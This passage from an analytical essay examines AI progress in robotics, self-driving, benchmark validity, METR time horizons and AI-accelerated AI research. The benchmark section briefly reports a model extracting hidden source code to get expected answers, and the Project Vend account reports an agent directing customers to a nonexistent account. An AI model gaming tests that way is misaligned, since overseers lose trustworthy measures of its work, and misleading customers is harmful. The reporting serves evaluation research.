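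The best-documented factory trial of a humanoid robot took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025. Salvador reports that Figure's robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months, or about one part every 50 seconds. The total shows that the robot could do useful work for a long period, but not how often a person had to step in.

At that pace, even a high success rate can mean frequent interruptions. A robot that places 95% of parts correctly makes a mistake about every 17 minutes, while one that places 99.9% correctly makes a mistake about every 14 hours. Success rates like those of GR00T 2 are excellent for research but poor for a production line, unless the robot can correct its own mistakes.

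The BMW job was also close to a static task, because the robot handled the same kinds of part in the same place. BMW also added safety barriers and improved the plant's mobile network. Wang has seen some warehouses make similar changes, rebuilding parts of their lines so that robots could take part in a trial. He adds that some robots overheat after an hour and a little dirt on a gripper can ruin its accuracy. Tang Kai of the delivery company SF Express says in 钛媒体 that no supplier has a robot that can do the same job around the clock.

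Home robots still rely on people for some of the skill. 1X's $20,000 NEO robot has basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar chores. If a person watches through the robot's cameras while it folds the laundry, the household saves time, but total human labour may not fall much.

### Driving

Self-driving cars have the longest record of any machine that does a changing physical task in public. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, equal to about 20,000 years of driving at roughly the American average of 13,500 miles a year. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers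 would have been over the same distance, according to the analysis.

City traffic changes from second to second, so this record is good evidence that a machine can take and keep a lead in changing conditions. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and it chooses which cities and roads to serve. The evidence is also much stronger for injuries than for deaths, which are rare. If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, the chance that equally dangerous driverless cars would cause none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). *Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, 2016) uses this reasoning with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the chance falls below 5% only after 275 million miles. Even 270 million miles without a death would therefore fall just short of the usual 5% standard for showing that driverless cars kill fewer people.

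On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

The closure differed from the changes a car meets in ordinary traffic. Cyclists and double-parked vans appear every day, so a large fleet meets them often enough for developers to train the software on them. But roadworks can change what a lane is for overnight, and police who block a road with a patrol car are ordering drivers not to pass. A human driver who has never been in that situation can usually work out what to do from knowing what police officers are for. Such events are too rare to have much effect on the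 average number of injuries, so Waymo's cars could be far safer than people overall and still handle these events worse than people do.

Several cars entered the closure, which can easily happen when they all run the same software and make the same mistakes. The regulator responded by removing the whole fleet from freeways, which it could never do with human drivers. A software update can also fix every car, but engineers have to find the fix first. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

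### When AI gives the instructions and people do the work

An AI system without a robot can still instruct people in physical tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference.

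The trial shows that AI models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap that chance could just about explain. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

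Both groups could look up written instructions, so a lack of information probably didn't hold most people back. Laboratory work also takes a steady hand, clean habits and the ability to notice when a sample looks wrong, and people usually learn these by practising next to someone experienced. This limits how far AI agents could make up for their lack of hands by hiring people, because they would need people who already had these skills.

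The result applies to models that are well over a year old. Models from late 2026 reason much better, and one that watched through a camera might notice and correct bad technique. Only a new trial could show how much such a model would help.

### Principle, data or hardware?

More data has so far kept improving robot models. In an NVIDIA experiment, more human video raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%, and Figure's success in unfamiliar homes rose from 9% to 56%. This suggests that today's models don't lack something essential, such as the reference frames that Hawkins attributes to the brain, because if they did, more data should soon stop helping. Moravec's explanation of his paradox, that evolution had a very long head start, does not imply a permanent barrier either.

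Remote control can help show whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its training data. When a person steers a robot through a task, the person does the thinking, so success shows that the robot's body can do the task. If a robot trained on such demonstrations then fails at the same task, the fault usually lies in its software or training. Robots' Last Exam also suggests that hardware is not the main limit, since the models could not use a simulated arm, which never overheats or wears out.

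Hardware better explains failures that a human operator could not prevent, such as overheating motors and worn parts. Touch involves both problems, because robots need better sensors and then years of recordings from them. The lack of a common standard will slow the work of collecting those recordings.

Installation is another obstacle. Copying software costs almost nothing, but much of the work of installing it has to be repeated at every site, which weakens the argument that one trained machine can pass its skills to a thousand copies. Sun Li, chief technology officer of TCL Industries, says in 钛媒体 that when his company moves an AI system to a second factory, the vibrations are different, the equipment needs recalibrating, the computer systems do not match and the old machines have to work with the new ones. He says training the model is the smallest part of the effort.

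The evidence suggests that short tasks in unfamiliar places are limited mainly by data and training, and whole shifts by hardware and reliability. The limits on short tasks are easing faster. Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September 2026, the best system will finish nine in ten of the benchmark's hardest tasks within a year, in about three minutes each. At the pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter. The higher projection is based on only three months of progress, and Playground sells evaluations of robot models. Liu, who sells robots, thinks that loading and carrying in warehouses are nearly ready for automation, but that rare situations in complex settings may take five to ten years.

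Even a robot model as skilled as a person would need robots to control. Salvador cites the International Federation of Robotics, which counted five million industrial robots in 2025, or about one for every 700 workers in the world. Factories were installing just over 600,000 a year. Most of those machines are fixed arms that could not draw blood or make a bed with any software.

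## How well benchmark scores predict real work

People who expect AI to outpace collective human intelligence usually start with benchmark scores, which have risen very quickly. Most benchmarks test work done at a computer, so the shortage of capable robots hardly affects the scores. The critics' case depends on how closely these scores match performance in a job.

### Why a score can be too high or too low

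Suppose a manager asks for a better version of the sales report. An employee has to find out what was wrong with the old one, who has the latest figures and whether a client has already seen them. A benchmark version of this job would supply the figures, define "better" and end once a program graded the file. It would involve no colleagues, and nobody would have to deal with the effects of a careless shortcut a month later.

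Automatic grading also checks less than an employer would. In SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, AI agents try to fix bugs in real open-source programs, and automated tests check their fixes. Human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed, for reasons such as poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

Some models pass tests without doing the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to a task. METR (2026) detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

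A model may also have seen a benchmark's answers during training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that leading models could reproduce the human-written solution to some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for errors.

The same audit found errors that made scores too low. OpenAI's researchers reviewed 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so even a flawless programmer who did not cheat might have scored only 84%.

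Poor tools have a similar effect. GPT-5.6's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 tripled when better software preserved its earlier reasoning. Test designers also limit how much computation an agent may use, while a company with a valuable problem can pay for more.

### How METR measures time horizons

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons.

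1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
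4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the 80% horizon.

The curve can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has these results.

| Human time for the task | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
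| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

All three points lie on the curve with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1. The agent's 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is half an hour. An employer who needs reliable work can therefore delegate only tasks much shorter than two hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

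The horizon has grown from two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR first put the Claude figure at 14.5 hours and then corrected it (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). METR published its latest update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, whereas METR's first study, in 2025, found a doubling every seven months.

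### Measuring very long tasks

METR can locate the 50% point accurately only if its collection includes many tasks the agent fails. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR added much longer tasks in its November update, but most of the human times for them are estimated rather than measured. The working-week figure is therefore less certain than the figures for earlier models.

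*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how far errors in human task times could distort the results. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so this error alone would not greatly affect predictions of when AI will reach a given level.

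Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons exaggerated the underlying improvement, but recent gains at much longer horizons do not have this problem.

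### Trials with working programmers

METR has also tested whether AI speeds up people's work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the projects in the trial for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 repairs and improvements they wanted to make anyway, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

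The programmers' knowledge of their own code probably explains part of this result. To set its time horizons, METR times people who are more like new employees, and in one small comparison its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the program's maintainers. If a newcomer needs two hours for a repair that a maintainer can make in 15 minutes, an agent that can do "two-hour tasks" saves the maintainer very little time. Explaining the problem to the agent and checking its answer may take longer than the repair.

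METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part before needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less. Neither difference was statistically significant. The real benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most.

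METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoided this problem by giving every participant AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of working time to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that better models help more on tasks with a clearly measurable goal. The pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI, and participants did not have to decide what was worth improving.

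### Freelance projects, office tasks and a small shop

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI can replace a person on a complete project. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings and small games. The average project had taken 29 hours. AI agents received the original brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, raised the best score to just under 4%.

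OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) gives a very different impression. Patwardhan and colleagues had experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other experts then compared an AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

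GPT-5 won or tied in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons but passed on only 1.7% of the freelance projects, so the contrast cannot be due to testing different models. The projects' length might explain GPT-5's low score, but it does not fully explain Opus 4.5's. A 29-hour project is about as long as four GDPval tasks, and GPT-5's chance of getting four such tasks right in a row is 0.388⁴, or 2.3%, which is close to its actual 1.7%. Opus 4.5 won or tied in about 60% of GDPval comparisons, so by the same reasoning it should have completed about 13% of the projects, but it completed less than 4%.

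The kind of work must therefore also matter. GDPval tasks come with full instructions, and most require a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, and in the first round agents often submitted incomplete work or files that would not open. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5's score is weak evidence of what they could do for a client.

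Running a business involves other people and lasting consequences. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Andon Labs and Anthropic then put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop started with $1,000 and had less than $800 after about a month.

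The simulated customers responded to prices by formula, but the real ones haggled and played jokes. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agents still needed supervision. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

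In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on ordinary office work from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of AI capabilities.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe their agents doing real work every day, and in November 2026 OpenAI published some of its findings in *Research acceleration* (2026). The first two rows of the table show the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those shares, treating every task as if it had the middle length of its group.

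| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

A 50% horizon of two hours is far shorter than the working week estimated from METR's tasks. The author and investor Ramez Naam considers this gap a reason to distrust the most alarming forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with those he derived from company data. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Faisal reports that Naam's horizons for real work were 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

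Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, while an OpenAI researcher delegating a task probably already knows the code. If METR's contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as an expert, a task that takes them 40 hours would take the expert two to eight. That could account for most of the difference between the two 50% horizons.

Some real assignments are also impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist. Suppose this is true of 15% of assignments, and that the agent from the earlier example, with its 50% horizon of two hours, receives a mixture of possible and impossible ones. Its overall success rate would be

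0.85 / (1 + *t*/2), with *t* in hours.

Its 50% horizon would fall from 2 hours to 1.4 hours, even though the agent would be just as capable as before. Its 80% horizon would fall much more, from 30 minutes to 7.5 minutes, because the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the tasks that are possible to reach 80% overall. Naam's comparison relies on the 80% horizon, which makes it unusually sensitive to this problem.

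The estimated rate of progress also depends on which fitted horizon is used. The 50% horizon for agents at OpenAI doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam's conclusion that real work is falling further behind the forecasts. However, the 80% figures require a long extrapolation, since the shortest tasks in the table take two hours. The kinds of task researchers delegated also changed between March and October. They may have learned what agents do well, which would make progress look faster than it was, or trusted agents with harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

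### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve when answers are easy to check. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can verify, and the best models solved less than 2% of them when Epoch introduced it in late 2024. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd says he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September.

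Checkable answers also let developers train models by trial and error. No program can grade a choice of research topic, and people may need years to find out whether it was a good one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

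*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark of research judgement in which models see 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored below it.

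With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, so the benchmark cannot show reliably whether newer models are worse than older ones. The gap between 60% and 77% is too large to dismiss as chance. However, agreeing with experts does not make a judgment right, because experts can follow the same fashion. Only later research will show which proposals were better.

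METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks requiring judgement to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

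### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. As evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended research, they cite an experiment in which agents wrote AI research papers and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. One round of rejections can show only that a gap exists. Researchers would need to measure both kinds of work more than once to show that it is growing, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do by repeating their tests with newer models.

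Comparing FrontierMath with TASTE gives better evidence of growth. In under two years, models went from solving hardly any FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them, while the newest models tested on TASTE did no better than their predecessors. OpenAI's 80% horizon also suggests growth, with the reservations already given.

The best counter-evidence is that models are also improving at open-ended work. A year ago, METR rated every model's attempts to design an evaluation "clearly below the bar". It now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though METR staff still would not use the results. GDPval also relies on experts' judgement rather than an automatic check, and its best score rose from 47.6% to 83% in about six months. Training on problems with checkable answers may therefore also make models better at work that is harder to check, at least when someone provides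 clear instructions and all the necessary files.

Improvements in the two areas are also hard to compare. A model that goes from useless to nearly useful at designing evaluations may have improved as much as one that goes from 30% to 90% in mathematics, but an employer would notice only the second change. If the first model improves a little more, its work could suddenly become worth paying for. The evidence favours Kapoor and colleagues on how the gap has changed so far, but it does not show that the gap will keep widening.

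### Which jobs the scores now predict

In late 2026, benchmark scores are a good guide to how well AI does work that comes with its own test, such as proving a precisely stated theorem, making a program faster, or translating code between languages when thorough tests define what the code should do. They are a fair guide to drafting professional documents from a complete brief, if an expert reads the result before anyone relies on it. They are a poor guide to choosing what to research, managing a shop where many customers haggle, or completing a long creative project for a client.

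A general score can hide large differences between tasks, even within programming. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company considering an agent for a particular job will learn more by testing it on fifty past examples of that job than from a public leaderboard.

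Hawkins thinks machines do best at static tasks, so he would expect benchmarks to overstate what AI can do. Scores do often overstate ability, but so far, whether someone can check the answer has predicted AI's success better than whether the task stays the same. Forecasting changes constantly, but events eventually show who was right, and AI has roughly matched excellent human forecasters. Models still judge philosophical arguments, which are harder to check, worse than people do, even though the standards for a good argument change slowly.

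That is less reassuring for people than Hawkins's distinction, because companies cannot stop the world from changing but can often make work easier to check. A software team can write more thorough tests, and a shop can prevent its agent from selling below a minimum price, whatever a customer says. Such changes bring a job closer to the conditions in which machines already do well.

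## Whether gains in AI could compound and become dangerous

AI research is one of the jobs whose results are easiest to check. When a researcher proposes a new way to train a model, a program can often measure whether the new method produces a better model with the same amount of computing. Critics of Hawkins consider this the most important job AI might learn, because better AI could then help build still better AI. Their argument has four premises.

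1. AI systems become good at AI research.
2. Better AI speeds up that research, so each improvement helps to produce the next.
3. The gains spread to other fields, including robotics.
4. AI becomes dangerous before it surpasses people at everything.

Hawkins's objection about the variety of human skills does not undermine the first two premises, because AI research needs only a small part of those skills. The pace of the physical world also matters less than in biology, since AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers. Hawkins is still right that we can't increase a machine's knowledge just by adjusting a setting. But the critics expect the research to produce machines that learn faster, which would then have to acquire the knowledge themselves.

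### How research could feed on itself

A simple model shows what "compounding" requires. Let *I* stand for all the AI research done so far. The returns to research, *r*, describe how much that research achieves: each time *I* doubles, AI software becomes 2^*r* times as efficient. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many of them on the same computers. Then, in suitable units, *I* grows at the rate

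d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*r*.

Each doubling of *I* takes twice as much new research as the last one, but the AI systems do research 2^*r* times as fast as they did during the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long as the one before. That is 1.41 times as long if *r* is 0.5, and 0.71 times if *r* is 1.5. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
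|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All five | 135 months | 60 months | 34 months |

If *r* stayed at 1.5, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall eventually as researchers ran out of good ideas. The model therefore applies only to the early stages. If *r* is below 1, AI keeps improving but there is no explosion, because each doubling takes longer than the last.

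Forethought cites estimates that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software performance, which would put *r* above 1. The estimates come from four narrow areas: two in AI, image recognition and learning by trial and error, and two kinds of program for solving mathematical problems. The AI data cover only ten years for image recognition and four for learning by trial and error, and the researchers who made the estimates warned of serious weaknesses in their methods. Improving a general AI researcher might also be much harder than improving an image classifier. One of Forethought's two authors later put the chance of an explosion from software progress alone at perhaps 40%.

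### Computing power, waiting and money

The model leaves out the computers that researchers need for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a rough formula that includes them:

speed of progress = (speed of research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If research labour becomes twice as fast and computing power stays the same, progress becomes only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling of *I* would then make progress 2^(1.5 × 0.55), or 1.77, times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it would take 13% longer than the last, instead of 29% less time as in the simple model. With a fixed stock of computers, an explosion would require *r* above about 1.8.

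However, more efficient software can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. According to Forethought, the computation needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. If the computation per experiment fell in full proportion to the other gains, the limit would disappear and the doublings would shorten as in the table. Researchers may not get the whole benefit, because they also want to test their ideas on ever larger models.

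Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If waiting for training runs takes a tenth of a research project's time and nobody can shorten the wait, the whole project can go at most ten times faster, according to the speed-up formula for partly physical work.

Forethought also describes a route to rapid progress that does not require *r* to be above 1. It estimates that each year, efficiency gains let companies run about ten times as many AI systems of a given ability, and new computers multiply that number by another 2.5, for a total increase of 25 times. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Suppose AI systems one day do as much research as people, say 100 units each. A year later, people would do 104 units and AI systems 2,500, so the total would be 13 times as large.

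This calculation assumes that the trends continue. Forethought thinks the largest training runs can grow by a further factor of about 10,000 before they reach limits such as electricity supply. At the recent rate of 4.5 times a year, that would take about six years. A critic of Forethought's argument objects that the trends depend on one another, because investors would buy fewer computers if software stopped improving. The critic also considers the comparison with people unfair, since human researchers get better tools every year too.

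Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. More revenue pays for more computers, which is a second way for progress to compound. But these figures don't show that growth sped up at any single company. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three or four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times, so the total grew faster because Anthropic made up more of it.

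### Measured speed-ups at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI.

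Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from METR's comparison of the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured improvement using Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
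|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Calculation that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index covers mainly well-specified tasks, so a doubled pace on it does not mean models are improving twice as fast at managing a shop or choosing what to research.

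METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. A rival explanation is better technique, which human researchers could have developed without AI's help. Epoch AI got the best fit to the speed-up it measured when it gave reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, a separate trend two to three times as steep. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, during METR's earlier period, so their arrival cannot fully explain a change that came a year later.

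Anthropic's code output allows a rough check. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added about eight times as much code per person each day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding and all other work matter equally to research, research output can be modeled as proportional to the square root of code × other work. With other work unchanged, research output per person would be √8, or about 2.8, times as high. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be about 1.8 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate.

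The agreement may be partly luck, because AI tends to write longer programs. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If each function now takes 1.8 times as many lines, the estimate falls from 1.8 to 1.5. It would fall further if much of the new code went into products, or into small improvements that nobody would have made by hand.

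Staff estimates are even less reliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's employee survey was weak evidence, partly because it was small and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In the best-known example of this difficulty, programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) But METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations,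 so it may be less conclusive than Mowshowitz suggests.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Using the private version of that report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference is well within the uncertainty of either figure, but it matters because Anthropic's safety rules refer to such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

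A twofold speed-up is large, but it would have to keep growing to show that the doublings are getting shorter. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the detailed discussion of possible bottlenecks.

### Can automated researchers find what is missing?

AI agents can already do some AI research without much help. In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents at Anthropic to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and a tendency to flatter users, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

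This result is impressive because the agents had to devise methods as well as carry them out. But each failure was measurable, so an agent could try something, check the score and try again. Deciding which failures matter, or noticing one that nobody has described, is a different kind of work. Models still do badly at judging research proposals, and Kinniment and colleagues could not use the new evaluations that models designed.

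Optimists reply that most AI research does not require much genius. They say researchers list twenty obvious things to try and then try them, which agents could do on a huge scale. Even if people still had to supply the deepest ideas, they would have far more time to do so once agents did the routine work.

Sceptics answer that faster research helps only if its method can find what is missing. If a machine needs to learn continually, as people do, and present designs cannot, a million agents might improve those designs for years without solving the problem. Hawkins could make a similar argument about reference frames, but his own project, Monty, weakens it. Monty is a computer program whose developers publish their test results, so automated researchers could also study and develop Hawkins's principles if they turn out to be essential.

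### How soon?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, changed its predictions sharply after METR's assessment. In August 2026, it had reported that its forecasts had hardly moved. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought by 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

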